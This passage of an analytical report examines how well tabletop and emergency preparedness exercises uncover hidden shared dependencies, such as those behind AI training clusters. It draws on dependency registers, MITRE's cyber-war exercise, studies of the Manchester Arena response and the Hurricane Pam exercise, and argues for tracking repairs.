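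A better exercise for finding shared dependencies would include several developers and the contractors who test their models. It could begin with a phone call from a stranger who says an AI model is in her company's database. Each developer would have to explain how it would find out whether the model was its own, say whether it could stop the test without the contractor's help, and name whom else it would warn. In 2026, Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public did not hear about Google's case until mid-September.

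## What exercises miss and how organizers try to correct it

Players in a tabletop exercise can report only what they know. Each of the AI developers that hired Irregular could have held a careful exercise and still missed the faulty network setting, because nobody who might have attended knew about it. Organizers have ways to work around this and other limits, though few people have measured how well those methods work.

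### The size of the search

Suppose a training cluster depends on 200 components, counting suppliers, power lines and software services. Any two of them might fail together for a reason that nobody has recorded. The number of pairs is

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

and the number of groups of three is

200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400

An organizer who examined one combination a day would need more than 54 years to cover all the pairs and about 3,600 years to cover all the groups of three.

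An exercise covers many pairs at once, but only a small share of them. If each exercise has a 5% chance of touching a given dependency, and the exercises are independent, 20 exercises will all miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Reducing that to 5% takes 59 exercises. Players may also fail to notice a dependency that the scenario touches. If they notice half of the dependencies a scenario touches, 20 exercises will all miss a given one 60% of the time.

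Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the same planners tend to invite the same people and worry about the same events. Suppose half of all dependencies lie entirely outside what these planners and players know, and each exercise has a 10% chance of touching any of the others. The average chance is still 5%, but the results are much worse:

| Number of exercises | Missed if the exercises are independent | Missed if half the dependencies are out of reach |
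|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 59 | 5% | 50% |

More exercises of the same kind will never bring the last column below 50%. Different players, planners or methods might.

### Dependency registers

A company can narrow the search before an exercise by filling in a dependency register, which lists what each part of a system relies on. Each of the 200 components needs one entry naming dependencies such as its supplier, location and login service. A computer can then sort the entries, and any supplier or building that appears more than once is a shared dependency. Filling in 200 entries is tedious, but it is far less work than investigating 19,900 pairs.

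Britain's financial regulators already require something similar of banks and other firms, which must identify their important services, map the resources behind each one, and show that they can keep disruption within a set limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms often leave AI off these maps. AI may be built into a product bought from a vendor, and the teams that assess AI models rarely share a register with the teams that plan for outages.

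Shelby proposes that firms list every AI component behind each important service and record how easily they could do without it. In one invented example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with an AI model. If it has also scrapped the old rules, it may have nothing to fall back on. Many firms would name human staff as the fallback, but Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm no longer has enough people who can do the work. A firm can find this out only by having its staff do the work.

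Shelby has not reported testing the framework at a real firm. Sorting the register's entries also won't reveal a hidden dependency, which by definition is missing from the register. But filling in the register requires asking questions, and the ones nobody can answer, such as which company hosts a login service, are good questions for the next exercise.

Inconsistent names can hide a match, too. One team might list a software vendor while another lists the cloud company whose servers that vendor rents. A firm's own register also can't show that its competitors rely on the same supplier. Shelby thinks only bodies that can see across a whole sector, such as financial regulators, could assess that.

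### Missing players

If a key supplier is absent, the other players have to guess what it would do. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and found that such absences led to false assumptions about other organizations' roles and capabilities. The obvious remedy is to invite more kinds of organization.

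MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, did this on a large scale in December 2024. According to MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025), more than 200 people from 70 organizations took part in a classified tabletop exercise about a long cyber conflict. Participants came from five metropolitan areas and represented governments and pipeline, electricity, IT, communications and rail companies, according to a session description from SANS, a cybersecurity training company. The organizers focused on dependencies between sectors rather than problems within one company.

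In one of the findings, MITRE warns that mutual aid agreements, under which organizations help one another in an emergency, may fail when many places need help at once. Suppose ten utilities each plan to borrow 100 repair workers from a shared pool of 300. The pool is large enough if an attack hits three of them, but if it hits all ten, they will need 1,000.

MITRE also found that operators often overestimate their backup communications. One participant said, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." Many operators count on voice calls, which may not keep working through a long outage.

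These findings are useful but general. MITRE's public summary does not name any dependency between two particular organizations, so outsiders can't tell how many the players found. Neither MITRE nor SANS mentions chipmakers or AI developers among the participants, so an AI company copying the format would need to add them.

A larger group also has more pairs to compare. Seventy organizations form 2,415 pairs, far too many for one meeting. Splitting the 70 evenly among the five metropolitan areas would give each group of 14 only 91 pairs, but nobody would examine a link between a pipeline in one area and a railway in another. The problem is worse for CISA's Cyber Storm IX, which had over 2,200 participants.

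Participants may not say what they know. Chambers and colleagues describe a study that found participants were less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain people, and that recommended small groups of people with similar levels of responsibility. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a contractor is unlikely to want to describe its weak backup system in front of its largest customer. Organizers could ask about such weaknesses privately beforehand and include the answers in the exercise without names.

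### Scenarios, red cells and the white cell's judgment

Organizers can only write scenarios they think of. Before 2021, Meta had rehearsed losing whole regions, but not losing the network that connected them.

An independent red cell widens the range of events in an exercise because its players look for weaknesses the organizers did not think of. The China team in Energy Siege found one in Qatar's gas contracts. RAND's exercise on a quarantine of Taiwan had no red cell. A red cell made up of the organizers' colleagues helps less because both groups have probably read the same reports.

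Red cells are also better at finding attacks than accidents. An adversary would not think of leaving a few bolts loose on a power line in Virginia. Organizers who worry about accidents could give maintenance engineers the same freedom to choose what breaks.

Organizers can also start from problems that earlier exercises revealed. One study in the review by Chambers and colleagues recommended this after its authors ran 31 tabletop exercises. This approach is a sensible way to check whether anyone has fixed the old problems, but it focuses on weaknesses organizers already know about.

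The white cell can make the same mistakes as the planners. If its members wrongly believe that a second site can run alone, they will approve a plan to move a training job there, and the after-action report will record a success. If two people judged the plan separately, their disagreements would at least show where the answer is in doubt.

Software can make the rulings more consistent. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used for their cyber exercises lets designers set the result of each action in advance, so every team plays under the same conditions. Designers found this difficult, partly because they had to specify what happens if the players never take the expected step, which is also worth considering for any white cell. But if the designers get a result wrong, the software will give every team the same misleading result.

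The best remedy is probably to write down the players' factual claims and check them afterwards. A calculation or simulation can often check claims about quantities, such as how long the stored fuel will last. If a player claims that the second site could restart a job within four hours, engineers could test this with a small job the following week. Simulation cannot settle every claim, since the model may contain the same mistake the white cell made. Even so, a list of twenty claims with five marked "false" would be much more useful than a statement that the exercise went well.

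### Compressed time and advance notice

A four-hour exercise about a six-week crisis runs about 250 times as fast as real life. A three-day fuel delivery takes 17 minutes, so players can easily treat it as immediate. They also do not get tired or run out of spare parts. MITRE warns that in a long emergency, staff may stop coming to work for personal or contractual reasons, which is hard to appreciate in a meeting room.

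*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which exercises that had people carry out their tasks under pressure revealed errors that discussions had missed. Organizers who can't run a whole exercise in real time could run just the most important part that way, such as restoring logins. They could also pause the scenario on days 3, 10 and 30 and ask what has run out.

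Short sessions also leave less time to talk. Vykopal and colleagues mention six tabletop exercises on ransomware, lasting 20 to 70 minutes each, which 90 decision-makers found valuable but too short. Organizers can easily add time by holding a second debrief a few weeks after the exercise, as Chambers and colleagues describe. This is especially promising for hidden dependencies, because a player who was unsure whether two sites share a supplier can find out before then.

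Advance notice hides other problems. If staff know a drill is coming, they can refuel the generators and look up the right phone numbers the day before. After a terrorist attack in Manchester, England, the city's emergency services held an unannounced exercise to test their initial response, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017*. An unannounced exercise shows who is on duty and whether they can find the plan. But surprise is less practical when the players come from 70 organizations, and it doesn't help anyone identify a dependency they don't know about, so it suits drills within one company better than large tabletop exercises.

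### Do exercises improve real responses?

It is hard to show that an exercise improved the response to a real disaster, because disasters are rare and researchers cannot assign them to cities at random. Skryabina and colleagues had an unusual chance to study this because an attack in Manchester soon followed two exercises there. In March 2017, the city's health services held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and, a week later, an operations-based exercise called Socrates, which simulated an attack with 187 casualties at the city's airport. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

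The researchers surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to that attack, and interviewed 21 of them. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their own training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Those who had taken part also rated the effectiveness of their response slightly higher, at 4.06 compared with 3.94, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

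The exercises made people feel better prepared, but the ratings do not show that they performed better. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective," which is too generous for a survey of people's opinions of themselves. The survey could also have missed a benefit, because some staff who had not taken part said they were helped by working alongside colleagues who had.

The interviews provide better evidence because they describe particular changes. After the exercises, blood transfusion staff fixed some simple problems that would otherwise have distracted them on the night of the attack. One doctor had learned to keep operating theaters free for patients with head injuries. Officials decided to follow a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals because the Socrates exercise had shown that the hospitals could cope. The study did not measure how many lives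 these changes saved, and the exercise was unusually similar to the attack.

Participants found Elsa, the tabletop exercise, less useful than Socrates, the hands-on one. Only 5 of the 13 respondents who attended Elsa said it had helped them respond, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended Socrates. Eight people attended both, and among those who attended only one, the figures were 2 of 5 for Elsa and 19 of 20 for Socrates. The samples are tiny, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose jobs differed from those of most respondents. The results still suggest that practicing a task prepares people better than discussing it.

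Reviews of the wider research on exercises are favorable but cautious. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covered 29 papers and concluded that exercises are an excellent tool but need more rigorous evaluation. Chambers and colleagues reviewed 15 studies for ways to design better exercises and were less impressed by the evidence. Ten of the studies described a single exercise, and only six reported enough about their methods to meet more than half of the quality criteria. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, which assessed 36 studies of nurses and nursing students, found that researchers measured very different outcomes, which makes the results hard to combine.

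Some studies measure more than confidence. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* lists a US preparedness course after which the average score on a knowledge test rose from 72 to 94. But this was a course rather than an exercise, and a higher test score doesn't show that participants could handle an outbreak.

Research on cyber exercises has better data but a similar gap. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) analyzed the emails and activity logs of 23 teams, totaling 76 learners. They classified each email by the kind of thinking it required, from simple acknowledgment to judgment under uncertainty. Teams were less likely to complete a task if their emails did not match the level it called for, with the odds of success about 35% lower for each step of mismatch. However, these factors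 explained only about 4% of the variation in results.

A separate statistical model used the text of the emails and logs to predict which tasks the teams would complete. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it ranked the completed one higher about 80% of the time. This could help instructors notice a struggling team early. Nobody has checked whether the same teams would do better in a real attack, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the exercise.

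| Study | Design | Sample | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skryabina and colleagues | Survey and interviews after real attacks | 86 health workers | Their own views of their preparation and performance |
| Chambers and colleagues | Review of public health exercises | 15 studies | Lessons about how to design exercises |
| Borchers and colleagues | Analysis of emails and logs | 23 teams | Tasks completed during the exercise |
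| Vykopal and colleagues | Questionnaires and discussions with instructors | 25 exercises, 743 trainees | Trainees' and instructors' opinions |

None of these studies measured how many hidden dependencies an exercise found. The closest evidence comes from *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants rated those exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. The countries that had exercised together still reported that doing so improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, so the benefit may have come mainly from better working relationships.

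### Hurricane Pam

An exercise can also reveal a serious weakness that nobody then fixes. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and volunteer groups met to plan for a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Katrina, compares what the planners foresaw with what the agencies did about it.

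The Pam scenario anticipated Katrina well. It included widespread flooding, 200,000 to 300,000 people who needed evacuation after the storm, and hospital generators that ran out of fuel or failed before patients could leave. Two days before Katrina arrived, FEMA warned in a slide presentation that the storm's effects would be worse than Pam's.

The planners knew that people rescued from the water would need buses to shelters. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, they wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers 50 hours before landfall. The head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans told them that the city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The workshop did find an important dependency, since a list of the city's resources might have shown the buses but not the shortage of drivers.

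It came too late to be of much use. The participants judged that planning for transporting people was less than 10% complete, and Katrina struck a month later, before any level of government had arranged the buses.

| Problem the planners foresaw | Preparation before Katrina | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors would need medical screening | Planners designed temporary triage centers and refined the idea days before the storm | Rescuers took some survivors to two of the three planned centers |
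| Rescued people would need transportation | The plan called for buses that nobody arranged | Many people spent days on dry ground without food or water |
| Hospitals would have to evacuate after a flood | Planners had no solution | An official email on the day of the storm noted that this part of the plan was unfinished |

The exercise was therefore only partly successful. The agencies carried out some of its ideas, and state and local officials later argued that these had made the disaster less severe, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). Most of the parts that failed required someone to sign a contract or spend money in advance.

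Money also limited what the exercise could cover. FEMA thought the original proposal too expensive, so the state cut six of the 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies already covered evacuation. Later, a workshop planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it had committed to the project by August 2005.

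Spending $15,000 on an earlier workshop might not have saved the people who waited for buses. It might have given the agencies up to eleven months to act instead of one. But a study published by FEMA's regional office in 2002 had already found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transportation, and three years later the agencies still hadn't arranged the buses. They needed a named official with a budget and a deadline more than another warning.

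The timeline's figure of 600 buses also needed checking. With 50 seats each, the buses could move 30,000 people at a time, so each bus would have to make seven to ten full trips on flooded roads to evacuate 200,000 to 300,000 people. One FEMA official at the workshop thought the evacuation would need 5,000 buses a day. A simple simulation could have shown whether either number was reasonable before anyone tried to hire the buses.

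### Tracking repairs

Manchester's police and fire services had a similar experience. In May 2016 they rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping center, and firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. When the arena was bombed in 2017, firefighters took more than two hours to arrive.

During both the exercise and the bombing, other services depended on one police inspector, the force duty officer, to coordinate the response. He had too much to do during the exercise, and another call for help could not easily have reached him on the night of the bombing either. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the head of the public inquiry called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity".

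After the attack, the emergency services created a shared radio channel, which their control rooms tested three times a day, and a dedicated phone line to the duty officer. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service dates these changes to May and June. If the services could make them within weeks, they could presumably have made them during the year after the exercise. The phone line made the duty officer easier to reach but did not reduce the number of tasks he had.

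The inquiry found that the police already knew about the problem with the duty officer, so writing it down again would not have been enough. ASIS International reports that some of the agencies had no system to ensure staff learned from exercises. FEMA's improvement plans are meant to fill that gap by tracking each repair until someone has checked it. The repeated load losses in Virginia suggest that advice alone may not be enough.

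Repairing more of the dependencies that exercises find may help more than running more exercises. If each exercise has the 5% chance used earlier of finding a given dependency, 20 exercises have a 64% chance of finding it. If organizations repair 30% of what they find, they will find and repair this one about 19% of the time. Doubling the number of exercises raises that to 26%, while doubling the share repaired raises it to 38%. The repair rate is invented, but the comparison illustrates why an organization with a long list of unfinished repairs should probably work on those before planning another exercise.

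Secrecy makes it harder to check whether the problems an exercise finds are repaired. MITRE offers its full report to American infrastructure operators and government agencies. This is a reasonable compromise because it reaches many of the people who could make repairs, but foreign suppliers and outside researchers can't read the report. Organizers could still publish how many problems they found, how many repairs are overdue and how many have passed a new test, without telling attackers what the problems are.
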